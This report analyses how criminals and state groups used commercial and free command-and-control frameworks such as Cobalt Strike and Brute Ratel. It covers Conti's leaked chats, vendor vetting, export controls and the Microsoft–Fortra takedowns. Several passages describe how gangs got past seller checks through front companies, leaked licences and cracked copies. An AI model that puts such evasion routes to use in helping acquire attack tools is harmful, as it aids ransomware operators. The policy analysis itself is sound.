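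Ransomware gangs have since adopted newer, free frameworks in a similar way. The Hacker News' *Russian Ransomware Gangs Weaponize Open-Source AdaptixC2 for Advanced Attacks* (2025) reported that a growing number of attackers were using AdaptixC2, some linked to Russian ransomware gangs. The security company Silent Push connected the framework to an apparent developer who had significant ties to Russia and ran a Russian-language sales channel for it.

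### Inside Conti

Conti was a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that broke into companies, encrypted their files and demanded payment to restore them. Two leaks show how it worked. In 2021 a disgruntled low-level member released its training manual, and in 2022 a Ukrainian researcher published almost two years of its internal chats.

Conti's leaked chats describe a group run much like a medium-sized software company. Krebs on Security (2022) found separate budgets for coders, testers, administrators, reverse engineers and the "pentesters" who broke into networks. In July 2021 a manager counted 62 employees, mostly low-level coders and testers, and by the end of the month the payroll had grown to 87. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022) also describes a recruitment department,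 specialists who disguised the malware, and negotiators who worked for a percentage of the ransom. Some coders did not know at first that they worked for criminals, and a manager told one applicant that the company made "software for pentesters".

The training manual was for the people who carried out Conti's break-ins. Cisco's research arm, Talos, translated it and found that Cobalt Strike was the main tool it described. The leak included what appeared to be a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. Talos concluded that Conti used operators of all skill levels, and that the instructions were thorough enough for "even amateur adversaries" to carry out destructive attacks. The instructions for at least one step used a slower method, done by hand, for something Talos had usually seen ransomware attackers automate. This also suggests that the manual was written with beginners in mind.

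The beginners worked inside an organisation, so this supports HD Moore's Law less strongly than it seems to. According to Check Point, the offensive team started work once someone had already got into a victim's machine. Other staff wrote the ransomware and kept the servers running. Testers had to recheck the malware about every four hours because Microsoft updated its antivirus software that often. After the attack, negotiators worked out how much the victim could afford. An outsider with the manual and a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike would have had none of this support. Talos based its judgement about amateurs on reading the manual, and did not identify an outsider who had used it successfully.

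The leaks are better evidence of a gain in scale. Conti had high turnover and recruited constantly, and its recruiters complained about how many applicants were unsuitable. Its wages were very small compared with its income. Ryuk, which many researchers consider Conti's predecessor, opened negotiations with demands of $600,000 to $10 million, and a single payment of $600,000 would cover a $1,500 monthly salary for 33 years. So Conti was probably short of capable people rather than money. A standard tool with a step-by-step manual eases that shortage because new recruits become useful sooner and the gang can replace them when they leave.

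It's hard to say how much of this Conti owed to Cobalt Strike in particular. A gang with dozens of programmers could have built its own framework or trained its staff on a free one. But the staff who followed the manual could not have built one themselves, so the same tool can give an organisation a small uplift and its individual members a large one.

### Who got which gain

The evidence for **entry** mostly concerns people with little skill, and it is the weakest of the four. Heinemeyer (2020), writing for the security company Darktrace, described a ransomware attack on an African retailer. He judged the attacker to be low-level because they used no custom malware and made little effort to hide. Making little effort to hide is a fair sign of low skill, but using no custom malware is a poor one, since Russian intelligence also uses off-the-shelf tools.

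The 2024 workshop paper *Attacking Operational Technology Without Specialized Knowledge* examined attacks on industrial equipment, which people traditionally thought required specialist knowledge. It listed the tools used in past attacks and the knowledge each one required, and found that a novice with only basic general knowledge could have carried out some of the attacks. This does not show that novices were responsible for them.

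Hilt and Zahravi argue in *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States* that free tools also let less well-funded states do things they previously could not. They list more than a dozen open-source tools that state groups have used, but the list doesn't show which states would have managed without them.

Novices also face a risk that skilled groups can more easily avoid. SecurityWeek's *New Campaigns Distribute Malware via Open Source Hacking Tools* reported on more than 100 GitHub accounts that offered hacking tools with hidden malware, aimed at novice criminals among others. A novice who can't read the code may infect their own computer by running such a tool.

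The best-supported gain from released tools is less development work, and the evidence ties it chiefly to organised criminals. Litvak's code matches show directly that attackers built published libraries into their own malware instead of writing the equivalent themselves. He told The Daily Swig that criminal groups had a bigger incentive to do this than state groups because they had fewer resources. State groups also save work this way, but they could more easily write the code themselves.

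The evidence on scale also suggests that organised criminals gained more, with Conti as the clearest case. Recorded Future (2022) described ransomware becoming a commodity market in 2020 and 2021, with more operators and more widespread attacks. Frameworks were only one cause of this growth, since gangs also rented out their ransomware and victims kept paying.

Attackers with an identity worth hiding, usually state groups, gain much more from concealment than novices with no track record. Turla, which investigators have linked to Russian intelligence, used Metasploit for the first stage of its attacks for two years. Litvak explained that if an attack failed, Turla could withdraw and leave only traces of a program that anybody might have used. Hilt and Zahravi add that attackers can pass for authorised testers.

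However, a shared tool hides who the attacker is better than it hides the attack. Intezer found many almost undetected samples of malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, by searching for programs that contained one published library. The US government and its partners warn in *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* that Chinese and Russian state groups also hide by using programs already on the victim's computers, so the extra concealment from a published framework may be modest.

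### Many small attacks and a few large ones

Novices can account for most incidents while organised groups cause nearly all the losses. The total loss from one type of attacker is

$$L = A \times n \times p \times \ell$$

where $A$ is the number of attackers, $n$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the share of attempts that succeed, and $\ell$ the average loss from each success. The following numbers are invented.

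| | Novices | Organised groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 20 |
| Attempts each per year | 20 | 200 |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 200 |
| Loss from each success | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Total loss | $5 million | $400 million |

Novices carry out 83% of the successful attacks here, but organised groups cause 99% of the losses.

Now suppose somebody releases a new tool. It doubles the novices' success rate, which adds 1,000 successful attacks and $5 million in losses. It saves the organised groups only enough time to make 10% more attempts, which adds 20 successful attacks but $40 million in losses. Anyone counting incidents would conclude that the tool had mainly helped novices, although the organised groups caused eight times as much of the additional damage.

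The result depends heavily on the assumption that novices cause small losses. If the tool also let 20 of the novices' attacks do as much damage as an organised group's, those 20 alone would add about $40 million. Letting a few novices do what only organised groups could do before therefore matters more than letting more novices break in, and the same applies to novices who use AI.

Real losses are at least as uneven as the invented ones. Conti attacked the Irish health service in May 2021, disrupting hospitals and forcing them to cancel many outpatient clinics. Krebs on Security put the estimated cost at more than $600 million. Novices would have to carry out 120,000 attacks at $5,000 each to cause the same loss.

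### Which attacks investigators see

Almost all of this evidence comes from security companies, which don't see a representative sample of attacks. They learn most about victims who can pay for protection or an investigation. A small shop that loses a few thousand dollars is unlikely to hire anyone to find out which framework the attacker used. kostastsale, ICSNick and colleagues, who publish detailed reports on intrusions, acknowledge in *2021 Year in Review* (2022) that their cases carry sampling and collection bias.

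Companies also prefer to write about notable attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, cites named groups and campaigns as examples of attackers using acquired tools. Few novices receive a name, so they rarely appear in such sources, including the reports Litvak used to label his samples.

The most careful attackers are also underrepresented, because some go unnoticed and others leave too little evidence to identify them. Ransomware gangs may look more dominant than they are, because they have to make themselves known to get paid. Conti even ran a website where it published victims' data. Its internal records are unusually detailed, but they describe only one gang, which Krebs on Security called perhaps unparalleled in its field.

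Detection counts can include authorised tests as well as attacks. Heppner reported that Metasploit components turned up in 73% of the incidents in which Sophos detected any tool of this type in 2019, but he warned that it was often difficult to tell an attack from an authorised test.

These biases make it impossible to say what share of attacks novices carry out, but they are less likely to overturn the conclusion about losses. In the invented example, novices would cause as much damage as organised groups only if investigators missed 79,000 successful novice attacks for every 1,000 they knew about. The comparison with state groups is much less certain, because the harm from espionage often can't be measured in money.

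## How did licensed tools reach criminals despite customer checks?

A seller can check a customer only before the sale, and most of the copies criminals used seem to have got out afterwards. Staff at some customers leaked copies, and other people altered the software to run without a valid licence. Criminals also got past the checks by having a real company buy for them or by setting up a fake one. The checks made the newest versions slower and more expensive to get, but there is almost no evidence that they prevented any particular attack.

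### What the sellers did

Fortra says it screens every Cobalt Strike trial request and order for "signs of subterfuge" and assesses its risk, considering where the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the product. It checks foreign customers against the US government's lists of prohibited buyers, and lets only approved people download the software. Some customers must also sign a statement of the permitted uses.

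Raphael Mudge, who created Cobalt Strike, wrote in a post on the product's website that his company had refused a request from a detective in a small-town police department. The department was real and its location raised no concerns, but the staff couldn't see why it would need such a tool. A few days after the refusal, they received an oddly worded follow-up and noticed that the sender had the name of an office copier. Somebody had apparently taken over the machine's email account. Checking only the department's identity would have let the request through.

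Trial copies were a particular risk because applicants could get the software without paying. Mudge wrote in another post on the Cobalt Strike site that the version 3.0 trial was the full product with deliberate "tells" that made it easier to detect. Its network traffic carried a standard test string that antivirus products recognise, and it lacked the encoding that helped the paid version avoid detection. From version 3.6, the trial also sent commands and results unencrypted. A criminal who used the trial against a company would therefore probably set off alarms, though an honest tester could still evaluate the product in a lab.

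Brute Ratel is a rival framework from Chetan Nayak, a former penetration tester. According to *Brute Ratel*, an article from the Center for Internet Security, his team checked each buyer's business and work history and required an official business email address. They accepted only bank transfers so they could tell where the money came from.

The British firm MDSec described the strictest checks of the three. *Nighthawk*, its article about the framework of that name, explains that the firm asks who ultimately owns each company that applies. It doesn't let applicants try the software on their own machines. Most get a two-hour video demonstration, which also lets staff see who they are dealing with. MDSec sells at least three licences at a time, which excludes freelancers and one-person firms, and it acknowledges public criticism of this policy. A minimum order keeps out novices and honest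 testers with little money, but a gang with millions can afford it.

When MDSec wrote the article, it had not seen any abuse of Nighthawk. Its customer checks may be the reason, but MDSec only decided to sell the product in 2021, so Nighthawk had probably not been on sale for long.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control for export. Each country puts the agreed list into its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to run instructions from outside.

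The controls apply to systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. A command-and-control framework therefore fits the description well, while a single exploit falls outside it.

The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first tried to put the controls into US law in 2015. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) expressly covered network penetration testing products. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. BIS also planned to refuse most licences for products that supported exploits for unknown flaws.

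BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposal, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters argued that it covered far more than intended, burdened legitimate trade and could cripple security research. The US government then renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack, and software that only provides basic updates.

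In October 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on exports of cybersecurity items. The published text set a start date of January 19, 2022, but the rule took effect on March 7, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*. It lets companies make most of these exports under a standing permission, without applying for a licence each time.

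eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the version in force in August 2026, lists the exceptions. Exporters can't use the permission for embargoed countries, or for government customers in a long list of other countries that includes Russia and China. Private customers in those two countries are mostly excluded too, apart from banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies. Exporters may also supply private customers there for reporting flaws or responding to attacks. The permission never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation.

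The new controls mostly did not cover Cobalt Strike. The Commerce Department had already classified it as encryption software when Mudge's company owned it, and under the 2021 rule that classification takes precedence as long as the encryption remains usable. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that products in this class are not "cybersecurity items". The 2015 proposal would instead have moved such products into the new category and withdrawn the easier terms available for encryption.

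Crowell & Moring's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, introduced the rule by describing how ransomware attackers misuse Cobalt Strike, yet the rule left that product under its existing encryption controls. Those controls do impose some requirements. Fortra reports its export sales and trials to the government, and Core Security's *Request a Trial of Cobalt Strike* tells applicants that the US government requires the vetting. In May 2022, BIS also added a bar on known misuse to the encryption exemption for certain products, as Global Compliance News' *BIS updates license exceptions related to cybersecurity items* (2022) reported.

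Free frameworks are largely exempt from US export rules, which do not apply to published software. Crowell & Moring caution that open-source software does not always count as published, and that developers of software with encryption must send BIS the source code. But once a framework such as Metasploit or Sliver meets these conditions, anyone may publish it worldwide. The rules are therefore strictest for products whose sellers already check their customers.

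British authorities classified Nighthawk as intrusion software, so two countries that follow the same agreement controlled two similar products differently. Nayak lived in India, so the US rule would apply to his software only if more than a small part of it came from the United States.

Whatever a tool's category, criminals can get around export rules. A gang can download a cracked copy without applying for a licence, or buy through a company in a friendly country and look like a permitted customer.

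### Cobalt Strike: free old copies and an expensive new one

A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike 4.0 appeared in March 2020. A year later, its maker told a human rights organisation that the tool would inevitably "occasionally be misappropriated". This considerably understated the problem, since Proofpoint's count of attackers' use of the tool had more than doubled in 2020.

Old copies continued to spread. Gallagher's *The Phantom Menace*, a Sophos report with data up to spring 2023, found many leaked versions available for free, although copyright complaints had removed some of the more public ones. Version 4.7's code had been circulating since autumn 2022. Criminals also sold later versions, and some rented out access for $5,000 or more. Gallagher thought only less experienced attackers would pay, because cracked copies were easy to find.

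Even Conti, an experienced gang, paid for a valid Cobalt Strike licence. Krebs on Security (2022) reported from the gang's leaked chats that it spent $60,000 on this in 2021, in a project that took months. About half the money seems to have covered the licence itself, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it on Conti's behalf.

There is some doubt about this account. Varonis' *ContiLeaks*, an analysis of the same leak, describes a $30,000 payment to an intermediary for Carbon Black, a defensive product that Conti had trouble buying directly. Conti may have paid the same fee for two separate purchases, or one of the accounts may have matched the payment to the wrong product. In both accounts, Conti got around a seller's checks by using an intermediary, but the evidence that it did so for Cobalt Strike comes mainly from Krebs on Security's reading of the chats.

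If that reading is right, Conti presumably thought a current licence was worth $60,000, even though it apparently also had a cracked copy of an older version that it could use for free. It may have wanted newer features, or a version that security products were less likely to recognise.

Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021, so $60,000 was about three hours' revenue. The months of waiting may have been a greater burden.

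### Brute Ratel: from customer checks to a cracked copy

Nayak released Brute Ratel in December 2020 and worked on it part-time until January 2022. Its main attraction was that security products had trouble detecting it. By mid-May 2022 he had sold about 480 licences to 350 customers, at $2,500 per user per year.

The first prominent report of misuse was *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal*, published in July 2022 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It examined a file that someone had uploaded on May 19 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of security products. The file looked like a job applicant's CV but installed Brute Ratel, and none of the 56 products that checked it flagged it.

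Unit 42 used a second sample to find suspected victims, including an organisation in Argentina and a textile manufacturer in Mexico. It judged authorised testing highly unlikely, partly because the victims were so scattered and somebody seemed to be running the server from a home internet connection in Ukraine. The inference is sensible, though Unit 42 did not report that any victim had confirmed a break-in.

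The packaging of the first file resembled earlier work by APT29, a Russian state group, but Unit 42 warned that this was not enough to identify the attacker. Sophos provided firmer evidence that criminals had the tool when it reported, also in July, that it had found Brute Ratel alongside Cobalt Strike in an attack by the BlackCat ransomware group.

Nayak said that a disgruntled employee of one of his customers had leaked the licence used in the attacks Unit 42 described. He traced it through an identifier in the attackers' files and revoked it, according to *Hacking groups move from Cobalt Strike to newer Brute Ratel toolkit*. In SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*, Vitali Kremez, who ran the threat intelligence company AdvIntel, said that former Conti members had created fake US companies to get through the customer checks.

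Both accounts may be right, since they concern different attackers, but each rests on one person's word. Nayak had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed a customer's employee rather than his own checks. Kremez tied his account to a specific set of attacks that began with the BumbleBee malware, but he did not name any of the companies.

Nayak could still revoke a licence at this stage, but he lost that control in September. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) reports that an archive containing a valid copy of version 1.2.2 appeared on VirusTotal on September 13. A cracked copy then spread across several of the busiest criminal forums, where people linked to organised groups showed interest. SC Media's *Brute Ratel post exploitation kit shared in hacking forums* also dates the first sharing to mid-September.

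Nobody has established who uploaded the archive. On September 28, Nayak accused his competitor MDSec of doing it. BushidoToken called the accusation unfounded and disproven. Nayak also said that a Russian-speaking group called Molecules had produced the cracked version.

Brute Ratel's developer then changed the licensing system to make it harder to crack, according to KPMG's *Black Basta ransomware now deploys Brute Ratel C4* (2022). The October report also said that attackers linked to the Black Basta ransomware were using the tool. They may have had the cracked copy, but other ransomware attackers had used Brute Ratel before that copy existed. MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Ratel C4* (2023) therefore gets the order wrong when it presents the leak of the cracked version as what led attackers to use the tool.

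Brute Ratel didn't replace Cobalt Strike, though many people expected it to. Gallagher found fewer than 20 distinct detections of it among Sophos customers from September 2022 to March 2023, not counting tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. The count left out some attacks because Sophos had blocked them as generic malware before anyone could identify the tool, but it would take a great many of those to close the gap.

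Gallagher suggested several reasons. Criminals complained about the interface, and they already had Cobalt Strike. The upload had also given security companies a full copy to study, and they quickly improved their detection. The leak let far more criminals obtain Brute Ratel but also reduced the tool's main advantage, so the low number of detections is weak evidence of how well the original checks had worked.

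Some attackers kept using it. Polish authorities identified a spying campaign, allegedly linked to Russian intelligence, that combined it with Cobalt Strike in at least one case. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intruder who used both tools while keeping access to a victim's network for nearly two months.

### How better vetting could have helped

The routes out of the sellers' control differ in how much a stricter check on the buyer could have done.

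| Route | Reported case | Could stricter vetting have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked trial | No specific case; MDSec calls trials on customers' own machines one of the likeliest routes | Sometimes, by refusing the trial |
| Cracked old version | Cobalt Strike 4.0, March 2020 | Unclear, since the source of the copy is unknown |
| Leaked code | Cobalt Strike 4.7, from autumn 2022 | Unclear, for the same reason |
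| Resale | Brute Ratel on criminal markets, reported by Gallagher | Only if the original buyer looked suspicious |
| Theft from a customer | Brute Ratel licence leaked by an employee, according to Nayak | Probably not, because the customer was genuine |
| Purchase through a real company | Conti's Cobalt Strike licence, 2021 | Only by discovering the secret arrangement |
| Purchase through a fake company | Former Conti members and Brute Ratel, according to Kremez | Yes |

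The seller clearly failed to establish who the buyer was only in the cases involving fake companies. In the other cases, the seller may have approved a customer that was what it claimed to be. Vetting can make each customer less likely to leak the software, but a seller with hundreds of customers needs all of them to keep it safe.

If each of $n$ customers has the same independent chance $p$ of leaking a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

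$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Nobody knows $p$, the chance that the tool leaks from a given customer in a year. If it were 1%, a seller with 350 customers, as many as Brute Ratel had in May 2022, would have a 97% chance of a leak each year, and a seller with 20 customers would have an 18% chance. If better checks cut $p$ to 0.1%, the larger seller's risk would fall to 30% a year but would still be about 65% over three years. Limiting the number of customers can therefore help as much as choosing them more carefully, though it also denies the tool to a larger number of honest testers.

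A leaked licence does less harm than a cracked copy, because the seller can cancel the licence, as Nayak did, but can't recall the copy. An AI developer couldn't recall leaked model weights either.

### What the checks still achieved

The checks probably delayed criminals. Brute Ratel had been on sale for 17 months when someone uploaded the file that Unit 42 examined, and for 21 months when the cracked version appeared. But part of this delay was the time criminals needed to hear about a new product that one man was developing in his spare time. Gallagher thought the later changes to the licensing system might have kept newer versions from spreading in the same way. If so, only attackers able to hide behind a front company could get them.

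The checks also made recent versions more expensive for criminals. Conti paid about twice the licence price, if the account of its purchase is right. Gallagher found a recent version of Brute Ratel on sale to criminals for $4,000, which was $1,000 more than Nayak charged. These markups might put off a novice but would hardly matter to an organised gang.

Attackers who wouldn't pay had to use older copies. This helped defenders, who had had longer to study those versions, but the old versions evidently remained good enough for many attacks. Sophos recorded hundreds of incidents involving Cobalt Strike in the first quarter of 2023, when free cracked copies were widely available.

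Licensing also made it easier to take legal action against misuse. Running a cracked copy infringes the owner's copyright, which gave Fortra grounds to have copies removed from public websites and helped it and Microsoft obtain a court order in 2023. A company that secretly buys a licence for a gang breaks its agreement with the seller, and possibly export law. Makers of free frameworks have much weaker grounds for such action, because their licences let anyone download and use the software.

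There is almost no evidence that the checks stopped anyone from attacking. Mudge's company didn't give a trial to the person behind the police copier, but nobody reported what that person did next. They could have found a cracked copy or downloaded Metasploit. Fortra's compliance statement lists its checks but not the number of refusals. MDSec says it has rejected many more would-be buyers than it has accepted, but mainly because they were in countries where it had decided not to sell, so most of them may have been honest.

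Conti's chats are the closest thing to a buyer's account, and they show that the gang kept trying until it succeeded. But Conti was one of the richest gangs in the world, which made it among the least likely to give up. A novice who applied for a trial, was refused and lost interest would appear only in the seller's files. Vetting may well have deterred some novices, and sellers could help establish whether it did by publishing how many applicants they refuse and why.

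## Did takedowns reduce abuse or move it to other tools?

The takedowns probably reduced some abuse and moved some to other tools. Microsoft and Fortra greatly reduced the number of cracked Cobalt Strike servers running at any one time. But yearly counts of all Cobalt Strike servers, including licensed ones, rose after the March 2023 court order, and several other frameworks became more common. Nobody has shown that the takedowns reduced the damage done by ransomware.

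### How the 2023 court order worked

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit used to target one criminal network at a time. In 2021 it began planning to disrupt the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike that many ransomware gangs used. Two of the unit's staff, investigator Jason Lyons and lawyer Richard Boscovich, explained the operation with Bob Erdman of Fortra in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike* (2024).

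They needed a way to make hosting companies act. Criminals often rent servers from ordinary hosts, and US law largely protects hosts from liability for what their customers do. That protection doesn't cover copyright, so a host that ignores a valid copyright complaint risks heavy damages. Boscovich recalled a jury awarding about a billion dollars against one internet provider.

The partners made two copyright claims. The first was over the cracked copies themselves, and the second was over Microsoft's code, which Lyons's team had found in ransomware that gangs installed with the tool. For the second claim, Boscovich relied on an appeals court's view in Oracle's dispute with Google that code of this kind can be copyrighted. The Supreme Court later decided that case for Google on other grounds.

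A copyright owner normally sends the host a notice and may have to sue if the customer objects. Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, sued first to save time. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted the order they requested on March 31, 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the suit was against 16 unnamed people, including members of the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups.

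Microsoft identified suspected servers using its antivirus software and services that scan the internet. Its automated system contacted each one, obtained a copy of the program that the server plants on victims' machines, and read the licence watermark inside. Fortra then checked the watermark against its records, because only Fortra knew for certain which licences it had issued and which of those had since been stolen.

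The system then emailed the company hosting each bad server, sending a couple of thousand messages a day. It had more than 30 templates to suit the laws of different countries. Boscovich said that nobody in the United States had contested a notice. Elsewhere the partners had to rely on local rules and goodwill, because a US court can't give orders to a foreign host. This was a serious limitation, since Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) found only 22% of command-and-control servers of all kinds in the United States, and 24% in China.

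The order also let the partners seize domain names without warning the owners, after they convinced the judge that the harm to the public outweighed the owners' right to be heard first. Seizing a domain can be more useful than closing a server, because infected machines that look up the domain then reach the partners instead of the criminals. In Health-ISAC's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*, the organisation's security chief, Errol Weiss, said this would release those machines from the criminals' control.

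Accounts differ on whether the order covered servers that criminals set up later. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reported that it did. Recorded Future's *2023 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2024) described it as limited to specific, named infrastructure, and suggested this was why criminals could recover so easily. Either way, the partners went beyond the first list and were still sending notices two years later.

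### A quick rebound, then an 80% fall

Recorded Future saw a noticeable drop in Cobalt Strike servers after the order, but the number returned to its usual range within a few weeks. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* said that the number of infected internet addresses had "plummeted", but gave no figure. Both could be right, because Recorded Future was counting the attackers' servers and Microsoft was apparently counting victims.

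Continued takedowns seem to have worked better than the first one. In August 2024, Lyons said that the number of active servers had fallen from about a thousand a day to "a couple hundred". In the same interview, Erdman put the reduction at more than 50%. The two statements are compatible, but Lyons's figures amount to a fall of about 80%, which is much larger than 50%, and neither man explained how he arrived at his number.

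By then, police forces had joined in. Britain's National Crime Agency led a three-year investigation called Operation Morpheus, which Europol coordinated and six other countries joined. It ended in July 2024 with an attempt to remove servers running unlicensed copies. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them, or 86%. That is a high rate of cooperation across so many legal systems, but it doesn't show whether abuse fell, because a criminal who lost an address could rent another.

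In March 2025, Fortra reported the results of the first two years:

- The number of unauthorised copies seen "in the wild" had fallen by 80%.
- The partners had seized more than 200 domains.
- The average time from detecting a server to taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains were generally under US jurisdiction, and he credited the faster takedowns largely to automation.

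The 80% figure comes from the company whose product criminals were abusing, and the company didn't publish its method or the counts behind the percentage. The figure may well be accurate. Lyons's numbers also imply a fall of about 80%, but they probably come from the same surveys, so they don't confirm it independently.

The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* overstates the evidence in its headline. The 80% figure is the drop in copies Fortra counted, which doesn't measure the drop in attacks because one server can control hundreds of infected machines or none. Fortra also said that criminals were abusing the tool far less often, but gave no number.

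The count also leaves out copies that nobody found. In 2021, Recorded Future's scans found 3,691 Cobalt Strike servers, while the security company BlackBerry, which also examined the programs that attackers planted, found roughly 6,000. So scans were probably missing a good share of the servers even before the takedowns. The takedowns then gave criminals a strong reason to hide from scanners, and Erdman said they had begun warning one another about being found. Some of the 80% may therefore be servers that are still in use but hidden from scanners.

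### Why another count went up

Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found 65% more Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 than in 2023. Fortra's figure measures something different, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

Recorded Future counted every Cobalt Strike server it could find, including those of legitimate testers, while Fortra counted only unauthorised copies. Growth in licensed use could therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* cited research by PwC and BlackBerry in which most of the Cobalt Strike deployments examined were cracked or trial versions. If 60 of every 100 servers were unauthorised before the order, an 80% fall would leave 12. For the total to reach 165, licensed servers would have had to increase from 40 to 153, and nothing suggests that Fortra's sales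 nearly quadrupled.

Better detection is a more likely cause of the 65% rise. Recorded Future greatly expanded its tracking in 2024, and its count of command-and-control servers of all kinds doubled. The count for Cobalt Strike rose less than that, so its use may not have grown.

There is also a difference between counting the servers that are running today and counting every server that appears during a year. The number running at once is

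$$N = r \times t$$

where $r$ is the number of new servers set up each day and $t$ is how many days each one lasts on average. Suppose criminals set up 20 servers a day. Recorded Future found in 2020 that command-and-control servers of all kinds lasted an average of 54.8 days. At 55 days each, 1,100 servers would be running at any time. If takedowns cut their life to 11 days, only 220 would be running, which is a fall of 80%. Yet the criminals would still set up 7,300 servers a year, and a yearly count would show no change.

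These inputs are rough. Fortra's takedown times start when someone detects a server, so servers last longer than those times suggest, and criminals may have changed how many they set up. But faster removal alone could plausibly produce most of the 80% fall. That would be a real achievement, because criminals would have lost four-fifths of their server time. Attacks would not necessarily have fallen by as much, since a gang that needs a server for only a few days might lose very little.

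### What the yearly counts show about other tools

If the takedowns pushed attackers to other frameworks, servers for those frameworks should have become more common after March 2023. Recorded Future has published yearly server counts since 2020, including those in its *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) and, most recently, its *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

| Year | Servers of all kinds | Cobalt Strike | Other frameworks |
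|---|---:|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 10,000 | 1,441 | Metasploit 1,122; Sliver 27; Mythic 28 |
| 2021 | About 13,500 | 3,691 | Metasploit 710; Sliver 169; Mythic 163 |
| 2022 | 17,233 | Roughly doubled | Mythic up by a third |
| 2023 | 36,022 | No notable growth | Havoc and Mythic growing; Sliver and Brute Ratel steady |
| 2024 | About twice as many | Up 65% | Sliver and Brute Ratel up significantly |
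| 2025 | No total given | Slightly down | AdaptixC2 enters the top twenty |

Mythic is another free framework. The years aren't strictly comparable, because the 2022 data stops at the beginning of September and the company kept adding detections. The company attributed the 2023 jump mainly to its own extra effort. The apparent fall in Metasploit in 2021 may not be real, because the company separately listed Meterpreter, a program that Metasploit plants on compromised machines. Meterpreter's count rose from 259 to 731, and the combined count rose from 1,381 to 1,441.

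Cobalt Strike stopped growing in 2023, after more than doubling in 2021 and roughly doubling again in 2022, which is the best sign that the order had an effect. Havoc and Mythic kept growing that year, as one would expect if some attackers had switched. But free frameworks had been spreading well before the order. Sliver and Mythic each grew about sixfold in 2021, when nobody was taking down Cobalt Strike servers on this scale.

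Sliver remained about as common in 2023 and became significantly more common in 2024. Recorded Future thought the focus on Cobalt Strike had probably contributed to the rise, as had Sliver being free. In 2025, RedGuard replaced Sliver among the five most common offensive security tools.

Havoc, a free framework that an individual developer published on GitHub, was among the main sources of growth in 2023. By 2025, it was one of three tools that together accounted for most of the offensive security tool incidents Recorded Future observed in the United States.

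Use of Brute Ratel also rose significantly in 2024, but it might have grown even without the order, since a cracked copy had been spreading since September 2022, six months before the order.

AdaptixC2 appeared too late to be a simple replacement for Cobalt Strike. Silent Push first saw criminals using it, alongside a malicious program called CountLoader, in August 2025, more than two years after the takedowns began. The DFIR Report also found an affiliate of the Akira ransomware gang using it. Attackers may have adopted it because Cobalt Strike had become troublesome, or because AdaptixC2 was new, free and good enough.

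Server counts can also mislead about which tools matter. Viper, a free framework, had the second most servers of any offensive security tool in 2023, but Recorded Future knew of no attack publicly linked to it.

Cobalt Strike's share of the servers running offensive security tools fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to about half in 2025, but this does not by itself show displacement. The share fell mostly because Recorded Future found more servers running other tools, partly because it had started tracking more of those tools. The number of Cobalt Strike servers fell only slightly. For example, if Cobalt Strike went from 200 of 300 servers to 190 of 380, its share would fall from two-thirds to half, although it lost only 10 servers while the other tools gained 90.

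Better evidence of displacement comes from a case in which investigators could follow the same criminals after a takedown. In August 2023, US authorities took down QakBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware, and its servers almost disappeared. The group behind it, known as TA577, reportedly carried on with other malware, including Pikabot and DarkGate. QakBot was back on a small scale by December. The takedown would have looked successful from a count of QakBot servers, even though the people who ran the network were still attacking. Counts of Cobalt Strike servers have the same weakness, because they don't show who ran each server or what that person did next.

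Attackers can also switch to free frameworks, against which copyright is of little use. Of the twenty most common offensive security tools in 2024, seventeen were wholly or partly open source. Domains can be seized on other legal grounds, and Microsoft went to court again in June 2026 to take control of domains linked to other malware. But a free framework has no central list of licences to distinguish criminal users from honest ones.

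### How an 80% fall can become a 10% fall

Even if Fortra's 80% did measure attacks, total abuse would fall by much less. It depends on how much of the abuse involved Cobalt Strike in the first place, and on how many of the affected attackers switched:

$$\text{overall fall} = s \times f \times (1 - m)$$

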